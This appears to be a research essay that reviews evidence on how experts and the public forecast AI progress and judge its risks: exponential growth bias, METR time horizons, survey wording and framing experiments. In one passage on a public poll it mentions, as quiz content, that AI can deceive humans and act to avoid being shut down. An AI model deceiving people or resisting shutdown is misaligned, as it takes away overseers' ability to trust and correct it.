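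Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students from it. More than 80% of each group thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but most of the students who thought this had also guessed too low themselves at the faster rate.

*Intuition and exponential growth* found that the hardest question was about the effect of slowing the disease, which 94% of the growth-rate group and 87% of the doubling-time group underestimated. Part of this follows from their other answers, since people who underestimate an epidemic will also underestimate the benefit of slowing it. But those answers don't fully explain the error. In Schonger and Sele's earlier report on the same experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, among students who answered this question first, 66% of one group and 76% of the other gave a figure smaller than the difference between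 their own two forecasts. Growth bias is usually cited as a reason to think people worry too little about AI. It may also make them undervalue a policy that would slow AI without stopping it.

### Tables, graphs and the early pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists test how well people forecast real exponential growth. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) showed Americans five weekly totals of confirmed cases as a line graph, a table or plain text, and asked for forecasts three, six and nine days ahead. In the first of their three experiments, in late March 2020, the average nine-day forecast was 281,000 from people who saw the table and 263,000 from people who saw the graph, both below the true total of 341,000. Although the graph group's average forecast was less accurate, that group rated its confidence higher,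 at 46 out of 100 compared with 41 for the table group.

When the researchers repeated the experiment ten days later with newer data, people guessed too high. The total reached 678,000, while the table group had forecast 718,000 on average and the graph group 807,000. By then the epidemic was slowing, so its curve was closer to a straight line. Fansher and colleagues considered two explanations: that people underestimate steep curves more than shallow ones, or that weeks of alarming news had taught them to expect explosive growth.

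The differences between tables and graphs are modest, and the researchers call their first two analyses exploratory because they departed from their original plan. They also excluded 400 of the first experiment's 1,198 volunteers for predicting that a running total would fall. The exclusion is reasonable because a running total can't fall, but it removed many of the lowest answers, so the public's average guess may have been worse than the published average.

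A graph's scale also affects how well people extrapolate exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling takes up the same height, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, which people are much better at extending. In an experiment with 122 participants, *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found less underestimation on logarithmic scales than on ordinary ones. The reader then has to remember that each equal step up the axis represents a larger increase than the one before.

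*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compares predictions for the end of 2020, made that April by 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. The experts were more accurate than even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic. This suggests that skill with numbers only partly prevents such underestimates.

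Some evidence suggests that correcting the bias changes what people want done. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Joris Lammers and two colleagues asked Americans in March 2020 to recall the case totals of the previous five days. Their answers formed nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 46%. People were more supportive of social distancing when the researchers corrected this misperception. But in that case people already knew what was growing and why it was bad, and the news was already covering the remedy.

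### Two experiments on AI

*Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) reports two experiments on several hundred Americans and concludes that exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate future AI. It also finds that people reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they chose the growth rate themselves. According to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, Meikle attributes this to motivated reasoning. Most people don't want to live in a world where AI is smarter than humans, he argues, so they decide it won't happen.

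The second finding is more interesting because poor arithmetic can't fully explain it. A participant might think that AI has a tenth of human intelligence and that its intelligence doubles every two years. Ten doublings over 20 years would give it about 100 times human intelligence. A participant who accepts both assumptions, sees the result and still expects AI to be below human level then rejects a conclusion that follows from those assumptions.

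However, people may have a good reason to reject the extrapolation. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a person asked for its growth rate may give a number without believing it describes anything, and may then rely on a more general judgment. People also know that fast growth tends to end. Wishful thinking, doubt about the unit and doubt about the next 20 years would all produce the same answers, so an experimenter would need to ask about each separately. The university reported the direction of both effects but not their size.

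Its announcement also contains an example of the bias. To show how badly intuition fails, Meikle offers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. The announcement gives the value of the doubled penny as more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

### What a doubling time implies for AI

The same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizon, which METR first estimated to double every 7 months and now estimates to double about every 3.6 months. From a starting horizon of 12 hours, such as that of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system's horizon would grow in 24 months to 12 × 2^(24/7), or about 130 hours, at the slower rate, and to 12 × 2^(24/3.6), or about 1,200 hours, at the faster one. The table compares these figures with the results of mistakenly adding the last 6-hour gain each time instead of doubling.

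| Assumption | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 6 hours every 7 months | 22 hours | 33 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 39 hours | 130 hours |
| Adds 6 hours every 3.6 months | 32 hours | 52 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 121 hours | 1,200 hours |

In working time, 130 hours is a little over three weeks and 1,200 hours is about seven months. A forecast that treats growth as linear will be too low by a factor of four at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one. Even a forecaster who compounds correctly will be off by a factor of nine if they pick the wrong doubling time.

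The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. In a one-year forecast, this uncertainty matters more than the choice between the two doubling times, which changes the result by a factor of three. After about 27 months, the choice of doubling time matters more, and its share of the uncertainty keeps growing.

### The forecasting record

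Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how a careful person can understand exponential growth and still be surprised. In mid-January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. A year of growth from five hours would give about 16 hours at a 7-month doubling time and 39 at a 4-month one, so her range covered most of the plausible trends. By early March, with ten months left, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, already half her median. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

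Her January forecast looks better in light of later evidence. In November METR put recent systems at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is well above her January median, at her 80th percentile, and less than half of her March guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. Still, she had assumed exponential growth from the beginning, so her January error was about the rate, and her March correction may have been too large.

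The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, also underestimated AI progress. This is good evidence that informed people have expected too little progress, but it doesn't show that they failed to compound growth. They could instead have misjudged how much money developers would spend or how well a new training method would work.

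*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes such misses as "exponential blindness". Its main example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models the same day, and the post says that these "effectively" debunked the paper. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser has likewise argued that people who see a slowdown are misreading an exponential. The extrapolators' case is that people have announced the end of the trend many times, each with a plausible reason, and that extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph would have given better predictions.

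The extrapolators were right about timing. Horizons rose from about 12 hours in February to about a week in November, so they did not plateau when the preprint predicted. But new points on a rising curve can't show that it will never level off, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until late in its rise. If horizons followed the standard logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,200 hours, their growth rate would still be 99% of its original value at 12 hours and 90% at 120. The 1% slowdown at 12 hours would be undetectable in estimates whose intervals span a factor of 12.

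Growth bias also affects guesses about when growth will reach a ceiling. Wagenaar and another colleague, Han Timmers, showed people a simulated pond that duckweed was covering at an exponential rate, and the viewers overestimated how long it would take to fill. A 12-hour horizon would need between six and seven doublings to reach 1,200 hours, which would take almost four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster. People who correctly expect AI to hit a limit eventually may therefore still be wrong to find that comforting, since a great deal can happen before then, and sooner than they expect.

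The opposite error is to treat growth as exponential when it is slightly slower. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* examines simulated epidemics in which new cases depend on the current total raised to the power 0.96 instead of 1. With its settings of one initial case and a growth rate of 0.4 a day, an exponential formula gives about 400 cases after 15 days, while the slower process produces about 220. After 25 days, the formula gives 22,000 and the slower process 4,500. The two curves are almost the same at first, so a forecaster who checked the formula against the first week would have had little warning of the later error.

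### Changes in the rate

A line can look straight on a logarithmic graph even though the growth rate is changing. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* plots the revenue of leading AI companies, which appears to grow steadily. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026, so its doubling time fell from about seven months to four. Part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If Anthropic slows down once it makes up most of the revenue, the acceleration will end.

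The best evidence on whether AI itself is changing the pace of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

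Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

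Extrapolations vary greatly across this range of speed-ups. If each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed number of index points and the old doubling time was 7 months, a 1.1-fold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to 6.4 months and a 2.9-fold speed-up would shorten it to 2.4 months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon after two years would be about 160 hours in the first case and nearly 12,000 hours in the second. METR's published doubling time for horizons hardly changed between January and November, although a figure averaged over a long period would be slow to reflect a speed-up.

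If AI speeds up the research that improves it, forecasts that extend the earlier trend will be too low. If the recent acceleration in progress came from one company's choices, or from benchmarks that suit its models, progress will slow again. *METR Time Horizons* includes such a scenario, in which the doubling time returns to 7 months by the end of 2026. Forecasters disagree mainly about how the doubling time will change, and a forecast that gives a single doubling time leaves this out.

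News coverage left out most of these details. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks and used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR also said a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it.

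### Growth in a metric and growth in danger

People who extrapolate AI progress often compare it with the first weeks of COVID-19, when case counts were small but growing exponentially. The comparison illustrates exponential growth well, but COVID case counts tracked harm more directly than AI time horizons do. Each case was a sick person, so a forecast of cases was also a forecast of roughly proportional harm. A time horizon measures hours of software work, and the danger from an AI system also depends on who can use it and what safeguards are in place.

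Danger may grow much faster than the metric or hardly at all, even when the metric follows the same curve. If an attack takes ten steps and a system completes each with a probability of 50%, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% a step, it will succeed about once in three attempts. But danger may hardly grow if the attack also requires a laboratory, a scarce material or a password that longer horizons don't provide.

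METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a reader who heard only one of them would come away with the wrong idea.

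This also limits how far growth bias can explain public attitudes, including any muted response to warnings of extinction. A person may expect horizons to reach 1,200 hours and remain calm because they see no path from long software tasks to catastrophe, and teaching them to compound growth correctly would not change that.

Graphs may make both problems worse. In Fansher and colleagues' experiments, people who saw line graphs were less accurate about the numbers and more confident in them. The researchers didn't test whether a smooth curve also makes people surer of what it measures, but that would be a natural mistake, because a single line suggests that a single thing is rising. Someone looking at METR's graph could easily guess too low for next year and still assume that the line shows AI's general abilities growing. Telling them the correct forecast would fix the first error but could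 deepen the second, because they might take "1,200 hours" to mean that a machine can do seven months of anybody's job.

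## Surveys: how the definition of advanced AI changes the answers

Forecasts of AI also depend on how the question describes the milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

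The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, when it should have been the same or earlier. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one large task, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it assigns the questions to researchers at random. In 2023, 1,714 answered the one about tasks and 774 the one about occupations. With groups that large, one is unlikely to have a much larger share of skeptics than the other, so the gap must come from the questions. The gap also appeared in both earlier rounds.

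| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For them, the 2116 date depends on extending a fitted curve more than 40 years past their last answer. But the forecasts also differed in the near term, reaching a 10% chance in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

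Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who got the occupation question had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go, before they answered it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in the study's preprint that researchers may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not about tasks. They may also have estimated when workers would actually be replaced, though the question was only about feasibility. Having to think of a last occupation seems likely to matter, because it makes people picture the hardest case, while "every task" brings no particular task to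 mind. To identify the cause, the team would have to vary one feature of the questions at a time.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. The 50% point was 34 years away among those asked to give probabilities for set years instead. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

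Wording had much less effect on the researchers' estimates of danger. Their median answers to three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment were 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of them put the chance above 10%. Laypeople's estimates may be less stable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples.

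The predicted dates are now mostly outdated. The researchers expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture by July 2026. The gap between the answers to the two questions still matters, because anyone who quotes "what AI researchers expect" has to pick one question, and few readers will know that the other exists.

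### Later surveys of experts

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, gives 2047 as the result of the latest large expert survey. Smaller groups have since given dates from 2030 to 2050, but for different milestones. As of February 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which criticizes the site's four-part definition of AGI.

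The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more precise definition in its survey of April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor and still qualify. This is an easier milestone than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but the median expert's date for it was 2050, three years later than the date given in 2023 for the harder milestone.

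Even 2050 overstates the experts' confidence, because the date applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance around 2057. A footnote in the same post also describes the milestone as exceeding "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher bar than a 90th-percentile employee. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about what the experts had forecast.

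Survey answers also depend on which experts are asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Grace and colleagues used the same term for their every-task milestone, and their result was 17 years later, so the definition can't explain much of the difference. People who choose to forecast AI progress probably expect more of it than those who don't.

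People also disagree about when AI will reach a fully measurable milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Yet all three groups expected about the same 80% horizon for the end of 2026, between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's two answers imply less than one and a half doublings in about ten years, and the experts' imply a doubling roughly every three years. METR's main trend is for the 50% horizon, which doubles in months. The definition can't explain these differences, and the answers look a lot like growth bias.

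### What 82% of voters agreed to

Polls of the public use looser language. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control them, and 8% disagreed. The published questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), does not define "smarter than humans" in that question. A voter who had read that GPT-5.6 has an IQ of 136 might think such systems already exist and want companies to stop building them. Another might picture a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, and agree because the restriction would change nothing soon.

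People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. A pollster can measure this by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, but all three of the institute's agree/disagree statements favored control. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that only 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks. In an NBC News survey that Smith (2026) describes in *Poll*, 34% of voters took that side and 57% said the risks were greater. The similar shares suggest that the agree/disagree format added little agreement in Verasight's poll, where at most 35% could have been agreeing automatically. If 35% of the institute's voters had also agreed automatically, 47 of the other 65 in every 100, or 72%, would still have agreed that companies should show control first.

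A more serious problem is that the statement mentions no drawbacks or alternatives. The institute also asked the same voters about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The ban would cover more systems than the statement, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but both would make developers wait for evidence of safety.

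| Question | For waiting | Against waiting, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control: agree or disagree? | 82% | 8% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban, or mandatory safety measures? | 21% | 66% |

At least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over safety measures. At least 61% agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI but did not choose the ban when safety measures were available. A campaigner who cites the 82% who agreed as support for a halt is therefore wrong about most of them. They want something done before such systems arrive, but most prefer rules to a ban.

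The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that wording matters, and reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight "framings". But the framings differed in what they proposed as well as how they were worded. 59% supported having government experts test models for national security risks, while 78% supported mandatory guardrails when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question that drew 78% contains no argument against guardrails. Questions that included counterarguments mostly drew between 59% and 69%. Majorities of that size, from both parties, are still good evidence that voters want some oversight.

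The institute's core mission, according to its earlier release *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, is to demonstrate that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. Its sample doesn't seem unusually worried, though. It found 56% of voters more concerned than excited about AI, and the Pew Research Center (2026), which doesn't campaign on AI, found 52% of US adults were in the same month. A sponsor has more influence over which questions voters are asked and which answers go in the headline than over how worried the sample is.

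### Human-level and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 US adults in October 2025 that defined its terms. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the descriptions respondents read. They described "expert-level AI" as performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and able to pursue complex goals by itself. They described "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Each description came with a list of examples.

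| Opinion | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should never be developed | 17% | 30% |
| Should wait until it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total | 57% | 64% |

Changing the definition from expert-level to superhuman AI made outright opposition much more common, but raised the total share of people who want AI to wait by only 7 points. Most people who want superhuman AI to wait would apparently say the same of AI that matches experts.

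Even the 13-point rise in outright opposition may not be due to the AI's level of ability. The same people answered about both kinds of AI, and the descriptions differed in tone. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. They also read that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks. A cleaner test would show each description to a random half of the sample and vary only the level of ability.

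The sponsor's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure covers people who want development "as quickly as possible" but leaves out those who chose development through normal business processes, which arguably better describes the status quo. With them included, support is still low, at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI.

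Both organizations also stress that people who know more about AI want more caution. Among those who scored high on a 16-item quiz about current AI, 71% opposed developing expert-level AI under present conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who know these facts probably heard them as warnings, so the quiz partly measures exposure to arguments about risk. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favor.

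### Swedish expectations

The best sample comes from Sweden. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), by Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, reports on a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. In answer to separate questions, 28.4% of respondents said AI would produce computers or robots able to do every kind of job as well as people can, and 33.9% said it would lead to superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control.

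More respondents expect superintelligence beyond human control than expect machines that match people at every job. This is odd, because superintelligent machines should be able to do most jobs at least as well as people. At least one respondent in twenty must expect the first but not the second. These people may be thinking of jobs like plumbing and nursing, which a superintelligence couldn't do without a good robot body. They may also have responded mainly to the idea of losing control, which films have made easy to imagine. Fors Connolly and colleagues note that their question about jobs resembles the one about occupations in the researcher survey, and that this wording may have made Swedes more skeptical.

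About 13% of the Swedes expected machines to match people at all jobs within ten years, while 49% of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll expected expert-level AI within two. The Americans answered a year later, and their definition covered only "a wide range of tasks". They had also just read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such AI. The Swedes first had to choose between "will lead to" and "will not lead to", with no option for being unsure, and the researchers counted everyone who chose "will not lead to" as expecting that machines would never match people at all jobs. Some of the 72% who gave that answer probably just doubted they would.

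### What "smarter than humans" means to the public

None of these polls asked people what they take "smarter than humans" to mean. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* reports that 43% of Americans think AI cannot reason better than humans. These people must think that smarter-than-human AI does not exist yet, if it is possible at all. Others may think it already exists, so two people who give a pollster the same answer may disagree about whether the policy would affect any existing product.

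The phrase may also add little to how people already feel about AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 17% of people thought AI would be mostly beneficial to people if it became more intelligent than humans, while 18% were optimistic about the long-term impact of AI in general. The questions differ in other ways, but the first figure should be clearly lower if the idea of superhuman intelligence alarmed many people who otherwise liked AI. People seem to answer partly from a general attitude, and the Swedish answers fit this explanation. Fors Connolly and colleagues found a group of about 42% of respondents in which majorities expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence, and a group of about 47% in which few expected any of them. A better definition might therefore change the results less than the researcher survey would suggest.

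Pollsters could find out what voters think "smarter than humans" means more cheaply than by running another large survey. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people explain what they think each one means as they answer. Pollsters could do the same with a few dozen voters, and ask whether the phrase covers a chatbot that outscores most people on an IQ test but can't read a clock.

Answers about policy are an even weaker guide to how people see the risk. In message research by the polling firm Engagious (2026), people supported six AI policies, including safety tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People who think a catastrophe is likely also don't necessarily treat AI as a priority. In a June poll by the magazine The Argument (2026), 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top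 two issues.

Public concern also hasn't risen along with AI's abilities. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, even as models improved greatly and their makers spoke increasingly openly of superintelligence. The figure doesn't change when someone goes from mildly concerned to terrified, so it may miss some of the effect. But if talk of superhuman AI had made many excited or undecided people worried, the figure should have risen.

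## Experiments and message tests on AI risk

Pew's flat trend can't show how worried Americans would be if company heads had never talked about superintelligence. Framing experiments, which randomly assign people to different messages, can measure how particular messages change people's worry. Researchers have tested headlines, articles, political statements and predicted dates. No published experiment seems to have tested how an IQ score, the phrase "smarter than humans", a capability profile or a time horizon affects beliefs about risk, so their effects have to be inferred from studies of other messages.

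### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about catastrophic risks, another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

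The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would look significant by chance alone. On a ten-point version of the scale, the rise was 0.31, but it did not remain significant after the correction.

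In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction. But in the third and largest experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher. The 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.18 to 0.40, so a drop of 0.42 among Americans is very unlikely.

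The experiments therefore count against the idea that extinction stories crowd out other worries in readers' minds. They can't show whether the stories crowd out other risks in newsrooms and legislatures, because a participant can rate two risks highly at once, whereas front-page space and legislative time are limited.

The wording of the capability question also makes the main effect harder to interpret. Respondents rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who thinks AI could help start a plague, but that governments will prevent it, has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their consistent finding still comes from the capability question. The headlines may have changed what people think AI can do more than what they think it will do.

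In the third experiment, participants considered existential risks much less likely than present harms but rated their potential impact about the same. The title of the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, fits the first finding better than the second. The similar impact ratings are odd, since existential risks include the end of humanity and present harms include biased software. A ten-point scale may leave too little room above "very bad", or many people may take "existential risk" to mean something well short of extinction.

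### Articles for and against AI

Longer messages can have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with 3,165 Americans, published in 2025, one group read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, another read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles covered subjects such as jobs, health care and education. On education, the favorable article promised personalized teaching, while the critical one warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

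| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on daily life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks moved people's expectations by almost four times as much as it moved their views on regulation. (Support for further AI development reportedly changed by the same 0.24 and 0.67 as the second row. That could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

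The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group didn't face this filter, so the readers may have been more patient than the controls. But that can't explain the main result, a 1.2-point gap between the two groups of readers on AI's effects, because both groups faced the same filter.

A phrase like "smarter than any human" is much shorter than these articles. In a 2021 experiment, Bingaman and colleagues tested messages closer to that length, each a single sentence with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who saw a favorable one, and 55% among those who saw one that warned of dangers, including the end of humanity.

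### Human-like wording

IQ scores and "smarter than any human" describe a program in terms made for people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like language changes how people see AI. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. About half read the articles in human-like wording, and the rest read the same facts in plainer wording. In one article on language models, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

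Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI will match doctors and teachers. Hou and colleagues judged the results by Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favor of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. The evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

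The evidence is weaker for language models alone. It favored no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence that human-like wording changed views on whether AI will match teachers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could still exist, or could build up over months of exposure.

This finding applies only partly to IQ scores. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the facts the same, while "GPT-5.6 has an IQ of 136" adds the fact that the model got as many puzzles right as a person in the top 1%. The experiment suggests that if such a headline changes beliefs, it does so mainly through the facts readers take from it, and less by making the model sound like a person.

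Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which predicted that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favor of a real change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but this result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. If people tend to answer the later questions more doubtfully, confidence would seem to fall whatever they had read. Hou and colleagues could have corrected for this by subtracting the change in the neutral groups, who answered the same questions, but they looked only at the change within the group of 97.

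It was unclear whether the articles on catastrophe made people more likely to agree that humans could lose control of AI. The group may have been too small to tell.

Participants also described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words, and those who had read about catastrophe described the chatbot in more human terms afterwards. This somewhat supports the suspicion that fear leads people to describe AI as an agent, as well as the reverse. However, this is also a before-and-after comparison. The paper calls a Bayes factor of 2.671 "strong" here and one of 2.893 "weak" a few lines later, so one of them may be a misprint.

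### Political statements and petitions

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured whether people would act, as well as their opinions. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most participants read a three-paragraph statement by an imaginary politician, and a control group read nothing.

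The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two. All three mixed predictions with proposals, so the experiment tested political messages rather than plain information about automation. Participants had to answer questions about what they had read correctly before they could continue.

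| Outcome | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Would sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement convinced more people that politicians should act, but it did not make people more willing to act themselves. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, fits only the results for the other two statements.

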